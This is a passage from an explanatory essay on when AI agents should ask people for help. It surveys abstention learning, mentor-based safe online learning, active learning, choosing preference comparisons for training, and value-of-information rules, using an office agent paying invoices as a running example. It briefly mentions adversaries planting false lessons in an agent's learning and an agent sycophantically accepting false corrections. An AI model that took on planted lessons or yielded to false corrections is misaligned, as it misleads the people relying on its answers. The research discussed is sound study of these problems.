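They also tried a version of the method on photographs and on gas sensor readings, using 600 rules for each. Every rule made some mistakes, so the strict version would eventually have discarded them all. The researchers changed it to discard a rule only when its errors passed a small threshold, and the learner then abstained about as often as the best rule, or less. The same change would help an agent that learns from fallible colleagues, because one wrong lesson would no longer eliminate a good rule.

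The opposite kind of feedback, which comes only after the agent answers, is just as realistic. An agent that declines a question without asking for the answer usually won't learn it, but an agent that answers wrongly may be corrected. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) includes this case in its study of learners that face a mix of ordinary inputs and inputs planted by an adversary. The learner may decline planted inputs without penalty, but declining an ordinary one counts as an error. Yu and Blanchard found that a learner can make its mistakes and wrongful abstentions a share of the inputs that shrinks toward zero, even if it sees labels only after answering. So an agent can learn without ever asking to be taught, provided that someone reliably tells it the truth after it answers.

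Some errors are still unavoidable. For one of the simplest classes of rules, and for any α between 0 and 1, Yu and Blanchard show that an adversary can force any learner into an average of at least T^α / 32 mistakes or at least T^(1−α) / 2 wrongful abstentions over T inputs. With a million inputs and α at one half, that means about 31 mistakes or 500 wrongful abstentions. The adversary chooses only the questions and every label is true, so the result doesn't cover planted lessons like those in CAPTURE, where the attacker supplies the false answer.

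### Mistakes that nobody can undo

A bound on the number of mistakes doesn't help much if the first one is a disaster. An agent that names the wrong form wastes an afternoon, but one that pays an invoice into a fraudster's account may lose the money for good. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees work by trying everything and seeing what goes well, which is unacceptable for a surgical robot and nearly as bad for an agent with access to the company's bank account.

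In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent has a mentor. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts on its own or asks the mentor and copies what the mentor would do. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent never sees these payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was.

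The objective is the product of the payoffs, which is the probability of getting through the entire run safely. This is far more demanding than a good average, because an agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through the run safely minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want regret to go to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the agent queries the mentor to go to zero, so that it learns to work alone.

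The agent can't query the mentor about every situation, so it has to apply what it learned in one to others that are similar. The assumption that allows this is called local generalisation:

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a in x. The left side is the change in that chance when the agent is in x but takes the action the mentor took in x′. The constant L limits how fast this change can grow as x and x′ become less alike.

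Even with a perfect mentor and local generalisation, if the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1 as T grows. This means that, in the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

The proof divides the range of situations into many sections and sets which action is safe in each one independently, so a query in one section tells the agent nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 queries, and that L is 1. At least nine-tenths of the sections never get a query, so the agent has to guess there and will be wrong about half the time, or in roughly 450,000 rounds. Local generalisation keeps the chance that any one error causes a catastrophe small,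 at 1 in 40,000 on average. But with 450,000 such errors, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 1 in 77,000.

The second result is positive. If the mentor's policy (a rule that assigns an action to every situation) comes from a class that isn't too rich, there is an algorithm whose regret and rate of queries both go to zero. Richness has two standard measures. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. Both are infinite in the impossibility proof. The positive result holds if the Littlestone dimension is finite, or if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are random enough that no small group of them is too likely.

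The algorithm has two parts. The first limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do. It gives each candidate policy a weight, queries the mentor at random, and lowers the weights of the policies that disagreed with the mentor. When it doesn't query, it draws a policy according to the weights. The second part limits how dangerous each departure can be. Before the agent takes the action chosen by that policy, it finds the most similar past situation in which the mentor took that action, and it asks the mentor if even that situation is too different from the current one.

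The similarity check is a good rule for an agent that can't undo its actions. It differs from asking whenever the agent has no answer, because an agent with a definite proposal still asks if no one has shown it that action in a similar case. For example, an office agent could pay a familiar supplier's monthly invoice without asking, but check with accounts the first time it is about to send a large sum abroad.

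### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 model covers safety but not usefulness, and an agent can be perfectly safe while achieving very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments where each action affects which situation comes next, sometimes irreversibly.

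The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and another leads to low reward forever. The agent can't tell which is which, and it can't learn by trying because its first choice is permanent. Some earlier theories hid this difficulty by judging an agent only on the situations it reached. An agent in Hell scores perfectly by that standard, because nothing it does there makes a difference. The 2025 paper instead starts the mentor and the agent in the same place, follows each along its own path, and compares their total rewards.

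The proof has three steps. The first shows that an ordinary learning algorithm, designed to receive the correct action in every round, still works if it receives it only in a random sample of rounds. The second adds the similarity check, so that the algorithm asks in unfamiliar situations and avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor. The third shows that any algorithm with this safety guarantee also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor.

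The third step is surprising because being safe in an environment doesn't guarantee success there. It works because the agent never sees how dangerous its actions are, so its behaviour can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. Its safety guarantee must therefore hold for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, including definitions that count drifting off the mentor's path as a catastrophe. The total shortfall in reward is at most (T + 1) times the agent's regret in the safety model. Since that regret goes to zero as T grows, the average shortfall per round goes to zero too, and so does the rate of queries.

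### How far the assumptions carry over

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. One reason is the number of queries. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the share of rounds with a query shrinks only as fast as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring constant factors, the bound after a million rounds is about 3% for n = 1, 53% for n = 10, and 93% for n = 100. These are upper limits, and a real agent might ask much less. But describing an invoice, its supplier and the company's rules takes far more than ten numbers, so the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that an office agent would rarely need to ask the accounts department for help. The researchers suggest starting the agent off with existing data so that it doesn't have to learn everything from queries, and most offices have years of records.

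The agent also has to judge similarity perfectly. It must be able to tell how far the present situation is from the nearest relevant precedent, though it doesn't need to know how to describe situations in numbers. This is a demanding requirement, because reliably recognising unfamiliar inputs remains a major open problem. The paper's example is a spot on an X-ray, where 3 mm and 3.1 mm normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure of distance would have to place the two far apart. Payments have many such jumps. A forged invoice may match last month's genuine one in everything except the account number, and an agent that compared the two as text would find them almost identical and pay without asking. Plaut and colleagues showed in 2024 that without local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even for a class of policies with a finite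 VC dimension.

The algorithm must also be given a class of policies that contains the mentor's. KWIK similarly assumes that the true rule is among the hypotheses. Nobody could write down such a class for an experienced accounts clerk. The mentor must also always take the same action in the same situation. Two clerks who handle foreign suppliers differently would violate this assumption if treated as one mentor, as would a single clerk whose instructions change in January.

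Regret is measured relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can have no regret and still cause a disaster. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better to avoid the application. The employee who asked about the Norwegian form clearly doesn't qualify as such a mentor. The theory supports asking a designated expert, not whoever happens to be in the conversation.

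These models also assume that the mentor always replies before the agent has to act, but a human mentor isn't always available. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, note that giving every deployed system a human supervisor may be impractical as the number of systems grows, and they study what an agent can learn without a mentor. Their agent starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations. In each round it can follow this policy, which may bring a small gain or an unlimited loss, or it can abstain, which is always safe but doesn't reveal what would have happened if the agent had followed its policy.

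Caution is necessary because, for some distributions of situations, an agent that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation is, has an infinite expected loss. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no agent can guarantee that its average shortfall will go to zero, because it has no safe way to find out where its policy works. Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm that acts only when the situation is close enough to familiar ones and the evidence so far doesn't show that acting there is harmful. Its average shortfall goes to zero if the situations come from any fixed distribution. An office agent with nobody to ask could do something similar by starting with payments it already handles well, gradually trying slightly different ones, and leaving the strange ones until the clerk is back.

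## Are the questions an agent cannot answer the ones most worth asking?

A KWIK learner has no control over its inputs. An office agent that requests teaching whenever it is stuck can likewise ask only about what its users bring.

An active learner can search its pool of unlabeled examples for those whose labels should improve it most, including ones that no user has asked about. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, describes this as letting the algorithm be "curious" and gives a small test with newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey. After 30 labels, a program that chose which posts to have labeled could identify the sport 81% of the time, compared with 73% for one given random posts.

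### A cut-off among 1,000 payments

Suppose the company requires a second signature on every payment above a certain amount, and the agent doesn't know the amount. It has a list of 1,000 past payments sorted by size, and it can pick any payment and ask an accounts clerk whether that one needed a second signature.

An agent that chooses its questions starts with the middle payment. If payment number 500 didn't need a second signature, neither did any smaller one, so the agent asks about number 750 next. Each answer halves the range where the cut-off could be. There are 1,001 possible positions, and ten halvings can distinguish 1,024, so ten answers are enough. In *Two faces of active learning*, Dasgupta does the same calculation for a problem where an ordinary learner needs a million labels, and gets about 20.

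Suppose the agent must never be wrong and sees the payments from smallest to largest. The cut-off could lie below the first payment, so the agent asks, and the clerk says no. The second payment is larger, so that answer doesn't settle it, and the agent has to ask again. This continues until the first "yes", and if the cut-off is at the top of the list, the agent asks 1,000 questions. It didn't know the answer to any of them when it asked, but it could have worked out the other 990 from ten well-chosen answers.

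The cautious agent asks so many questions mostly because of the order of the payments. If they arrive in random order and the cut-off is in the middle, the same agent needs only about 14 questions on average. It has to ask only when a payment falls between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes" so far, and random payments narrow that gap quickly. Dasgupta calls this kind of learner "mellow" because it asks about any example whose label it can't infer, while an "aggressive" learner looks for the most informative example. When examples arrive at random, mellow learners still need exponentially fewer labels than ordinary learners in a wide range of problems.

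This supports Kashyap's proposal. An agent that asks whenever it is stuck can learn fast if its users bring a varied mix of questions, but it will learn slowly if the questions drift in one direction, as they might at a growing company whose payments get a little larger every month.

Users sometimes bring better examples than the agent could find. Suppose the second signature applies only to a narrow band of amounts that covers 10 of the 1,000 payments. An agent that picks its own questions doesn't know where the band is and may need about 100 questions to find a payment inside it. If an employee complains that the bank returned her payment because it lacked a second signature, the agent gets such an example without asking. It can then find both edges of the band with at most about 20 questions, by repeatedly halving the range left to search.

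Active learning helps less when the rule has exceptions. If the best simple rule gets 10% of payments wrong, Dasgupta's bounds imply that a learner aiming for high precision needs roughly a tenth as many labels as one that samples at random. That reduction is useful, but much smaller than going from a million labels to 20.

All of this assumes that the agent can ask only for labels. It could instead ask a person, "Above what amount does a payment need a second signature?" and learn the cut-off from one reply. A request for teaching can be a request for a method, and one method can replace many labels. This may be the strongest point in favour of Kashyap's version, and standard active learning leaves it out. But the clerk has to be able to state the rule. A clerk who works by habit may give a round number and forget the exceptions, so the agent could usefully check the answer by asking about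 a few well-chosen payments.

### Uncertainty that an answer can remove

Most problems have no neat order to search, so an active learner needs a way to score each possible question. The simplest is uncertainty sampling, which picks the example the model is least sure about. For a yes-or-no label, that is the example with a predicted probability closest to 0.5. An agent that asks whenever it is stuck follows a rough version of this rule.

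A model can be unsure because it hasn't learned something or because there is nothing to learn. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, cite demonstrations in which learners that asked about whatever they were most unsure of kept choosing examples with noisy labels. More labels don't make a random outcome predictable, so such a learner can waste all its questions on these examples.

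Another method, query by committee, uses several models that fit the labels collected so far and selects the examples on which they disagree most for labeling. Settles reports that committees of only two or three models have worked well in practice.

Expected information gain also takes account of how confident each model is. If the models are equally credible, it is

gain = h(average of the models' probabilities) − average of h(each model's probability)

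Here h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer in bits. It is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The formula subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew which model was right from the total uncertainty about the label. The difference is how much the learner should expect to learn from the label about which model is right.

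Suppose the agent has two equally credible models of whether an invoice from a Norwegian consultant needs a certain tax form. One gives a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's own uncertainty is only 0.47 bits, so the expected gain from asking is about 0.53 bits. If the clerk says yes, the credibility of the first model rises from 50% to 90%, which also improves the agent's predictions for other invoices.

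Suppose the agent is predicting whether an employee will want her report as a file or as a link, and she chooses on a whim. Both models give each option a probability of 0.5. The average is again 0.5 and the total uncertainty again 1 bit, but all of that uncertainty would remain even if the agent knew which model was right, so the gain is zero. The agent may still want to ask her a clarifying question about today's report, but her answer would not help it predict what she'll want for the next one.

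The agent could truthfully say "I don't know" in both cases, with the same 50% confidence. But the uncertainty is reducible only for the tax form, so "I don't know" justifies a request for teaching only there. An agent that can report only a single confidence level cannot tell the two cases apart.

However, the formula can miss useful questions. If neither model has ever encountered a Norwegian form, both may output 0.5 because they lack relevant data, and the gain will be zero even though the clerk knows the answer. A committee is useful only if its members cover the real alternatives, and this is hardest to arrange for topics that are completely new to the agent, which are the ones Kashyap would teach first.

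Houlsby and colleagues also note that information gain doesn't account for how the learner will use the information. An answer could settle a big disagreement about a form the company no longer uses.

### Odd questions and neglected ones

A learner that looks for the highest score can end up asking strange questions. Settles describes a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which a neural network learned to read handwriting by generating images for people to label. Many of the images were unrecognisable blends of several characters, and people couldn't sensibly label them.

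Strange questions are less of a problem if no person has to understand them. Settles also describes a laboratory robot from 2004 that designed its own yeast experiments and ran them to get the labels. Its materials cost a hundredth as much as those for random experiments would have.

A question about a real example can be a poor choice too, if the example is so unusual that its label says little about any other. One remedy is to favour typical examples:

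score = informativeness × (average similarity to the other examples)^β

The constant β sets how much typicality counts. Suppose the office agent has no idea how to handle a single payment to a research station on Svalbard, and is moderately unsure about ordinary Norwegian suppliers, dozens of which the company will pay this year. Uncertainty alone favours asking about the research station, but it is better to ask about the ordinary suppliers. GreaterWrong's *Reliable prediction* describes another remedy, which is to ask only questions that come from a realistic model of what people ask. Krishna and colleagues did something similar when they trained their Instagram agent on people's own questions.

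An agent that asks when it is stuck largely avoids the problem, since every question comes from a user's real task. It also tends to meet common questions early. In this respect it is better than a naive active learner.

It has the opposite weakness because it never asks about things it is confidently wrong about. Dasgupta's example also works for payments. Suppose 45% of payments are very small, 45% are very large, and the rest fall into a lower-medium and an upper-medium group of 5% each. Every payment needs a second signature except the very small ones and the smaller half of the upper-medium group.

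The learner begins with a few random labels, which probably all come from the very small and very large payments. It places its cut-off somewhere in between, say in the upper medium group, and from then on asks only about payments close to the cut-off. It never asks about the lower medium group because it is sure those payments need no second signature. Its error rate settles at 5%, although a better cut-off would get 2.5%, and labelling more payments close to its current cut-off never fixes this.

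The learner can fix this by keeping every cut-off that could still be right, rather than a single best guess, and asking whenever those cut-offs disagree. It will then ask about both medium groups. A language model that gives one confident answer doesn't work this way. Some of the questions most worth asking are ones it would answer confidently but wrongly, so the office agent would need other ways to find its errors, such as corrections from users or the occasional random questions in Gangrade and colleagues' method.

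### Which replies should people compare?

Learning from human feedback also requires choosing which questions to ask, because every comparison takes up someone's time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 1 between two replies' scores means that a person prefers the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time. A gap of 2 raises this to 88%, and a gap of 4 to 98%. If the reward model predicts a gap of 4 with high confidence and is correct, asking for a comparison adds almost no information, because the person's choice is already predictable. A prediction of 50% is ambiguous in the way the tax form and the report were, because the two replies may be equally good, or people may prefer one that the reward model has not learned to score higher.

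A system that chooses its comparisons therefore usually has several reward models. It generates multiple replies to a prompt, scores them with each model, and shows people a pair on which the models disagree.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, tested an early version of this on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred, taking three to five seconds per pair. The method could teach behaviour that is hard to specify in a program. For example, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

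The researchers chose the pairs by training three reward predictors, collecting ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and keeping those on which the predictions varied most. They repeated the training with random pairs, using simulated judges. Choosing by disagreement "actually impairs performance" on some tasks, and the researchers called their method a crude approximation.

One reason may be how it measures disagreement. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), which follows the same approach, measures it as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of predictors that prefer one of the two clips. With three predictors, every split vote scores 2/9, whether they strongly disagree or all see a near tie and lean slightly different ways. The two clips in some of the chosen pairs may therefore have been equally good.

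The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the ball in play endlessly. Comparisons have to cover what the agent is doing now, and an agent that asks when it is stuck meets that condition automatically.

### Chosen pairs against random ones

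Modern language models have learned far more before this stage of training than those game-playing agents had, so each comparison may matter less. Experiments from 2026 have had conflicting results on whether choosing which comparisons to use is worth the effort. Several use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In online DPO, the model produces the replies to be compared as training goes on.

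*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit in choosing prompts by the model's uncertainty. The researchers trained four models with up to 7 billion weights to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions. Their method selected the prompts on which the model's replies were least predictable, then the pairs of replies with the largest predicted difference in quality. Models trained this way did not consistently win more comparisons than models trained with random selection, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

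Active selection did help in one case, when the researchers trained the small model Gemma-2B to be harmless. Random selection lowered the model's scores on standard tests by an average of about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another, because some runs collapsed completely. With active selection, the scores hardly changed.

This is mostly evidence against plain uncertainty sampling. A model's replies to "write a short poem" are unpredictable because there are many good poems, and asking people about the replies won't make them more predictable.

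*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty and got better results. The system produces 20 replies to each prompt, and several reward models each vote for the best one. If the votes are widely split compared with those for other prompts in the batch, the system asks a judge to compare two of the replies. Otherwise, it uses the reward models' own verdict as the label. This is close to the KWIK learner that asks only when its hypotheses disagree.

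The system also discards pairs for which the individual reward models give probabilities close to 0.5. It averages h(p) across the models, using natural logarithms, and drops any pair with an average above 0.6, where the maximum is 0.69. If two models give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.33 and the system keeps the pair, but if both give 0.5, the average is 0.69 and the system drops it.

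On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, AERO used 31,500 labels, while online DPO used 64,000. AERO's win rate was 15.3% against 12.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares replies. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, AERO used 18,300 labels against 38,400 and scored 44.4% against 40.5%, though this was a single run. On a smaller Llama model, the results for AERO and two other active methods were too close to tell which was best.

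AERO had a higher average win rate than a version that sent the same share of prompts to the judge but picked them at random. This held at every number of labels the two had in common, so the benefit came from asking about the right prompts, not just from asking less. Discarding the toss-ups helped only slightly, which is a little disappointing given the theory.

The best question for learning what people prefer may not provide the best training example. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models reply to each prompt and compared several ways of choosing which two replies to label. They then used the labelled pairs to train a language model and, separately, a reward model. The table shows how much each improved on its starting score, which was 0.506 for the language model and 0.290 for the reward model.

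| How the system chose the two replies | Gain for the language model | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always the same small and large model, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain comparisons produced a worse language model than choosing at random. It produced a slightly better reward model, but the researchers treat a difference that small as noise. Choosing pairs of replies with a large gap in quality worked much better, and 5,000 to 10,000 of those labels produced a better language model than 60,000 random ones. Melikidze and colleagues think a clear contrast gives a cleaner signal than a choice between two similar replies.

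The language model gained most from a method that required no questions and assumed that a large model's reply is better than a small one's. The method produced a poor reward model and did badly with other training methods, but it shows that an example can teach a language model a lot even when its label is nearly certain in advance and so carries little information.

This may also explain why the results differ. Oh and colleagues also looked for large gaps, but among replies from a single model, which were probably similar in quality. AERO queries the prompts on which its reward models disagree, but it also trains the language model on clear contrasts, which it labels itself.

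The largest claimed reduction in labels comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The team trained a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, using the reward model's uncertainty to help choose which replies to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched a standard one that used 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect one million labels to match one billion under the standard method. But the choice of replies can't explain all of the tenfold reduction, because the new method also included a change to keep training stable and updated both models after every 64 prompts. The standard method collected all its comparisons before training.

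The labels in all four experiments came from reward models or other AI judges, not from people. Christiano and colleagues also used simulated judges when they compared chosen pairs with random ones. Unlike these judges, people can get bored or be confused by an odd pair. The judge in AERO also gives the same verdict every time on a given pair. People are less consistent, especially when replies are of similar quality, so the savings could shrink with real raters.

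### What preference training leaves out

Active selection still leaves the choice of prompts to the developers. DeepMind's prompts came from an internal collection, and the other three teams used public datasets. The raters are also rarely the users. Singhal and colleagues note that some commercial systems ask users to compare two responses, but they did not study a system that keeps learning from its users this way.

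A separate program, not the language model, chooses which replies to compare, usually based on how uncertain the reward models are about which reply people will prefer. If two replies name different wrong forms for the Norwegian supplier, the reward models may all predict that people will prefer the more polite one. With no disagreement, there is no reason to ask people about the pair, so nobody finds out that the language model can't name the right form.

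A comparison can give at most one bit of information. If the company has 64 forms and each is equally likely to be right, naming the right one gives six bits. A person could therefore teach the agent in one typed reply what would take at least six comparisons.

The office agent could combine the proposal with active learning. It could list the questions it failed to answer during the week, and on Friday ask the clerk about the few whose answers would settle most of the others. These would all be questions that employees had actually asked, and the agent would no longer have to take them in order. But the employee who needs the Norwegian form on Tuesday can't wait until Friday.

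## When is asking worth more than guessing?

On Tuesday the employee needs the Norwegian form, and the agent has a fairly good idea which one it is. It could name that form or ask the accounts clerk first. The better choice depends on how often the agent guesses right, how often the clerk is right, and how much trouble an error and a question would each cause.

### A rule for one use and for many

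Let p be the probability that the agent's guess is right, and r the probability that a taught answer is right. Let L be the cost of an error and c the cost of a question, in the same units. If the agent guesses, its expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it asks, it pays c for certain and still makes an error with probability 1 − r, so its expected cost is c + (1 − r)L. Asking is cheaper when

c < (r − p)L

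The right side is the value of information, meaning how much a decision is expected to improve from learning something before making it. CAPTURE uses the same rule for its clarifying questions, with the loss from an error set to 1.

If the agent keeps the answer and uses it n times, it pays for the question once and gets the benefit every time. Asking is then cheaper when

c < n(r − p)L

Suppose a wrong form costs 10, a question costs 2, and the agent's guess is right 90% of the time. The expected costs are:

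| | Guess | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| One use, teacher always right | 1 | 2 |
| Five uses, teacher always right | 5 | 2 |
| Five uses, teacher right 92% of the time | 5 | 6 |

The agent should guess when there is only one invoice and ask when there are five. But if the teacher is right only 92% of the time, the agent should guess even when there are five. The lesson then adds only 0.2 per use, so asking is better than guessing only if the agent will use the lesson more than ten times.

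If the teacher is less reliable than the agent's guess, asking isn't worthwhile no matter how often the agent will use the answer. More uses make it worse, because the agent repeats the wrong lesson. This is usually true of the employee who asked for the form. If she would pick the right form half the time, r is 0.5, and an agent that is right 90% of the time shouldn't replace its guess with hers.

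A clarifying question helps only with the current task, so it has to save at least as much effort there as it takes to ask and answer. A request for teaching can be worth making even when it takes more effort than it saves today, because the agent can reuse the answer on later tasks.

The agent has to forecast n, and the forecast may be wrong. This may be the only Norwegian supplier the company ever has, or the form may change in January. The forecast should include only uses in which the agent still has the lesson and applies it. Asking can also leave one person worse off while others benefit. If the employee does know the form, and the agent asks her when it expects five uses, she loses 2 by answering on an invoice where a guess would have lost her 1. Her colleagues save 4 between them. The company gains at her expense, which is a good reason to put the question to someone whose job includes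 answering it.

The agent can also choose how much to ask for. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) applies a method for siting warehouses to robots that learn from people. Teaching a skill is like opening a warehouse in that it takes effort once at the start, then a smaller amount for each task the robot does with the skill. The planner picks the option that takes the least effort per task. If asking for the Norwegian form takes 2 units of effort and covers five invoices, that is 0.4 units per invoice. Asking how accounts picks the form for any foreign supplier might take 6 units and cover 40 invoices, or 0.15 units per invoice, so the planner would pick the longer lesson.

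If the agent puts p at 0.9 but is right only 70% of the time, the expected loss from guessing is 3 instead of 1, and the agent should have asked even for one invoice. When nobody can undo a mistake, the average loss is a poor guide, and the agent does better to follow the rules for working with a mentor.

### When someone will correct a wrong guess

The calculation so far assumes that the agent learns nothing from guessing. Suppose instead that a wrong form is returned immediately, and the employee finds out the right one and tells the agent, at a cost of 1. The first guess has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrong guess costs 10 for the error and 1 for the correction. After that the agent has the right answer, so the expected cost is 0.1 × 11 = 1.1, however many uses follow. Asking a perfect teacher costs 2, so guessing is better even for five uses.

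This is the best argument for Kashyap's "let me try". The argument is stronger if the agent shows its guess to someone before anyone acts on it, because a wrong guess then only has to be corrected. The expected loss falls to 0.1, plus the time the person spends checking. But that person has to be able to recognise a wrong form, and the employee often can't.

The result also depends on whether people notice errors. Suppose the agent repeats a wrong form until somebody notices, with a 50% chance of that at each use. A wrong guess then leads to about 1.94 errors over five uses, and the expected loss from guessing rises to about 2.03, slightly more than from asking. With these numbers, guessing and waiting for corrections is better than asking only if people catch more than about half the errors. The case for guessing is weaker still if the agent is sycophantic and accepts false corrections.

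### Doing nothing, asking or acting

For a single use, the rule is an old one that researchers in pattern recognition call Chow's rule. They use it to decide when a classifier should reject a case instead of labelling it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which an error has a loss of 1, a rejection has a loss of c, and the classifier should reject a case if its most likely label has a probability of 1 − c or less. This is the rule above with a perfect teacher and one use. In the office example, a question is a fifth as bad as an error, so the threshold is 80%, and a guess with a 90% chance of being right is good enough.

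*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a more general form of Chow's rule, in which the classifier rejects a case whenever the expected loss from answering is at least c. Some errors can then count as worse than others, so the same agent might guess which form a supplier needs but not which account to pay. But Chow's rule is about abstention. The classifier accepts a loss of c to avoid one possible error, and the rule leaves out the value of anything it might learn.

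*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied similar reasoning to software that interrupts people. Its example was LookOut, which worked alongside Microsoft's email and calendar software. Each time the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or drafted an appointment, depending on which had the highest expected value.

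Suppose that doing the right thing is worth 1, doing the wrong thing is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.8 either way because it is a small nuisance. LookOut should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 80%, and draft the appointment if it is above 80%. If the user is busy and asking is worth only 0.4, LookOut should never ask, because the better of acting and doing nothing is always worth at least 0.5.

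Horvitz argued that these values change with the user's attention. An unwanted appointment window is worse for someone focused on another task, so the program should be surer before it acts. He also found that people spent longer on long messages before turning to the calendar, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them.

LookOut had two other ways to avoid a bad guess. If it couldn't tell which day a message meant, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. An office agent could likewise say that the form is one of two on the accounts page. LookOut also learned without asking, by recording whether the user opened the calendar soon after reading a message. The office agent could watch which form the clerk attaches to the next Norwegian invoice. This takes up nobody's time, but the agent would learn which form to use too late for Tuesday.

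### Assistance games

LookOut asked about what the user wanted, and it relied on values that its designers or users had set for each outcome. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced a more general model of the same problem, called an assistance game. A person and an agent work for the same reward, but at the start only the person knows what earns it. The agent learns this from what the person says and does. Asking can help the agent earn the reward by giving it a better idea of what the person wants, so it doesn't need a separate drive to ask, such as the confidence that Kashyap wants to instil.

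Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, turned this into a method for language models called REVOIR. Solving such a game exactly is out of reach when people can say anything, so REVOIR looks only one step ahead. In the version for answering questions, each turn goes like this:

1. A language model lists five hypotheses about what the user means and scores how well each one fits the conversation. The scores become weights that add up to 1.
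2. The model drafts an answer and scores it against each hypothesis. The weighted average, minus the cost to the user of reading the answer, is the immediate value of acting.
3. The model writes five possible clarifying questions. For each question and each hypothesis, it simulates the user's reply, updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores it. The average score, minus the cost of reading the question and replying, is the value of asking.
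4. If the user can correct a wrong answer, REVOIR also simulates the corrections and adds their expected benefit to the value of acting.
5. It asks the best question if the value of asking is higher, and otherwise it gives the answer.

One test question was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which could mean the 1947 film with Edmund Gwenn or the 1994 remake with Richard Attenborough. Suppose REVOIR gives the 1947 film a probability of 0.7, a right answer scores 1, and each question or correction subtracts 0.2. If the user can't correct its answer, naming Gwenn has an expected score of 0.7 and asking which film the user means has an expected score of 0.8, so REVOIR asks. If the user can correct it, naming Gwenn has a 30% chance of being wrong, but the correction then leads to a score of 0.8. That raises the expected score of naming Gwenn to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, so REVOIR answers.

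### What REVOIR achieved

One test was ADAPT, a simulated kitchen where an agent carries out tasks like making an omelette for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of those preferences the agent has met by the end. REVOIR met 56% to 59% when it had examples of other users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions met 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

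REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked, by about six points, but only with the examples. Without them it scored 50% to 52%, about the same as always asking, with one-eleventh of the questions. The second result is more informative because it shows how many of the questions were useless. The test put almost no penalty on questions, so the penalty alone gave little reason to ask fewer. REVOIR mostly stopped when it predicted that further answers would make no difference to the meal.

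The other test used questions with several possible meanings. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that valued questions by expected information gain, whether or not the information would improve the answer. With a small Llama model and the most generous allowance for long messages, the results were:

| Method | Questions | Corrections | Correctness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
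| REVOIR, answer final | 5.6 | none possible | 0.553 |
| REVOIR, user can correct | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, answer final | 9.1 | none possible | 0.536 |
| Information gain, user can correct | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.556 |

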